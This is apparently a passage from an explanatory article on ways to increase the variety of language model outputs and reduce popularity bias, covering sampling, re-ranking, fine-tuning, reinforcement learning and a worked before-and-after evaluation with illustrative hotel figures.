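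The loss in quality can also outweigh the gain in variety. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training text, and that its output at that temperature was less realistic than the training text. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) reports that a temperature of 1.5 lowered a small model's quality score by 0.81 points, and that generating several replies and choosing among them by vote recovered only 0.17 points.

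### Choosing outside the model

A program can also pick an item at random from a catalogue of trees, hotels or papers and have the model describe it. Every item is then equally likely to be chosen, and the chosen item will be real if the catalogue is accurate. But the catalogue has to suit the request, and a random hotel may be a bad one. One compromise is to use the model or customer ratings to remove unsuitable items before the draw.

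Weighting the draw controls how much it favours well-known items. If oaks get 1,000 page views a day and hornbeams get 50, weighting by page views makes *oak* 20 times as likely as *hornbeam*. Weighting by the square root of page views reduces that to about 4.5 times.

Re-ranking keeps the system's candidates but changes their order. One established method, maximal marginal relevance, builds a list one item at a time, choosing the candidate $i$ with the highest value of

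$$\lambda\,\text{rel}(i) - (1-\lambda)\max_{j \in S}\text{sim}(i,j)$$

Here $\text{rel}(i)$ is the candidate's relevance, $S$ is the set of items already chosen, $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity between two items, and $\lambda$ determines how much relevance counts. Suppose *oak* is already on the list and $\lambda$ is 0.5. *Red oak* has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity to *oak* of 0.9, so it scores 0. *Palm* has a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2, so it scores 0.25 and goes on the list instead.

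This makes each list more varied, but every user may still get the same list. Re-ranking for exposure counts how often the system has recommended each item and moves up those it has rarely recommended. With forty equally good hotels and a thousand visitors, it would send 25 visitors to each hotel instead of all of them to one. If the system only promotes hotels whose predicted rating is within 0.1 points of the best, no visitor gives up more than 0.1 points of predicted rating. This limit is reliable only if the predictions are accurate, and they may be too low for hotels with few reviews.

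Re-ranking can only promote hotels that are already candidates, just as PopDebias can only help when there is a fixed list of options. Other models are one source of extra candidates. Liu and colleagues trained a program to choose which of 18 open models should answer each question. This raised the combined score for quality and variety from 23.8% to 26.3%, while always choosing the best model would have reached 33.0%. Answers took two to three times as long, mainly because the program often chose larger models. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, even always choosing the best model would have gained only one percentage point.

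### Training for variety

Retraining is the most expensive remedy, and if a model's weights are private, only its developer can do it. One approach is to fine-tune the model on examples that already have the desired spread. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large surveys. They divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. Before training, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers were more concentrated than people's. With enough examples, all four models came close to 1. On programming tasks, some models were initially more varied than people, and training reduced their variety towards the human level.

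Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between people's match rate and the model's can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people's distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01 and two people's answers match 20% of the time, two of the model's answers can match at most 30% of the time. But this approach needs many human answers and reproduces their narrowness.

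Reinforcement learning can reward variety directly. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write eight replies to each request and used a classifier to group those with the same meaning. Each reply's reward was its quality multiplied by its diversity, which is the share of the other replies that differed from it in meaning.

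Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Those two each have a diversity of 2/3, and the other two each have a diversity of 1. If the repeated jokes have a quality score of 0.9 and the others 0.7, multiplying quality by diversity gives rewards of 0.6 and 0.7, so training favours the rarer jokes despite their lower quality. A joke with a quality of 0 gets a reward of 0, however original it is.

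The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning. The win rate is a measure of quality, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model and training | Distinct answers per question | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, quality × diversity | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
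| Llama 3.3 70B, quality × diversity | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Rewarding both qualities therefore produced better answers as well as more varied ones. An example from Li and colleagues shows what these scores can miss. When a user wanted one online shop for a leather wallet, the larger model answered Amazon all four times before training. After training, it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy. These answers are more varied, but all three brands are established, so less concentrated answers need not be much less biased towards popular names. The retrained model also gave several lines of reasons each time, although the user had asked for just one suggestion without the thought process.

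Several methods from 2026 build on this approach. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, which gives the model numbered roles, such as "You are role 3", and rewards each role for answers unlike those of the other roles. A reply earns this reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's replies to the same prompt. Penalties discourage tricks such as switching language. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades before this training and 40 after it. Its average score on general tests also rose by 10.3 points. If the prompt contains no role, the model answers in its standard way, which suits questions with one right answer. Users therefore get the extra variety only if the software supplies the roles.

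Ordinary training on problems with checkable answers does not help rare correct solutions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, Liv G., Henderson and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instead stored one correct example of each type of solution their model found and trained on the stored types equally. In a 3-billion-parameter model, this increased both accuracy and variety, while ordinary training increased accuracy but left one solution dominant.

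*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trained models to give a set of answers in one reply. These models gave more of the correct answers to medical and general questions, but their top answers were less accurate than those of models trained to give a single answer. Which training is better therefore depends on whether users will read the whole set.

### A before-and-after test

A remedy that works on poems may fail on hotels, so anyone adopting one should test it on their own requests. The tests before and after should use the same prompts, model, number of answers and settings, apart from any settings that belong to the remedy. They should count only the answers users will see. If the model lists ten hotels and the software shows users one, the evaluator should collect 200 lists and count the hotel the software picks from each, instead of counting all 200 names in twenty lists.

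Suppose a travel company does this for one city, after using booking numbers to decide which hotels count as little known. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 200 | 200 |
| Well-known hotels | 188 | 116 |
| Little-known hotels | 10 | 70 |
| Invented hotels | 2 | 14 |
| Modal share among real hotels | 62% | 18% |
| Average usefulness, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

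The modal share shows whether the remedy has only created a new favourite, as the request for an unusual fruit did. The evaluator should calculate this share from real hotels only, because invented names are often all different and would make the answers look more varied than they are. The number of little-known hotels shows whether the new answers are also less famous.

Invented hotels rise from 1% to 7% of all answers. Among answers that aren't well-known hotels, one in six is invented both before (2 of 12) and after (14 of 84). The model is as reliable about obscure hotels as it was, but users now see seven times as many invented ones. An overall accuracy of 93% wouldn't show that one in six of these less familiar answers is invented. The test also needs a large enough sample, because the true rate could still be about 3% even if none of 100 obscure answers were invented.

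The evaluator should check hotel names against a register or booking catalogue, because a second model may mistake a plausible made-up name for a real one. A real hotel can also be a wrong answer if it has closed or is in another city with the same name.

People who might make the request should rate how useful each answer is without knowing which version produced it. The evaluation should also consider what each person usually chooses. Lichtenberg and colleagues compare recommendations with each user's own history and count a shift toward either more or less popular items as bias. By that standard, a remedy that recommends unknown guesthouses to someone who likes large hotels overcorrects, even if the guesthouses are good.

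The company should decide how much loss of quality it will accept before it sees the results. A fall in usefulness from 4.1 to 4.0 may be acceptable in exchange for 60 more recommendations of little-known hotels, but 14 invented hotels are probably too many. The software could look up each name in the booking catalogue and sample again whenever it finds no match. This would remove the invented hotels and keep the little-known ones that the catalogue lists.
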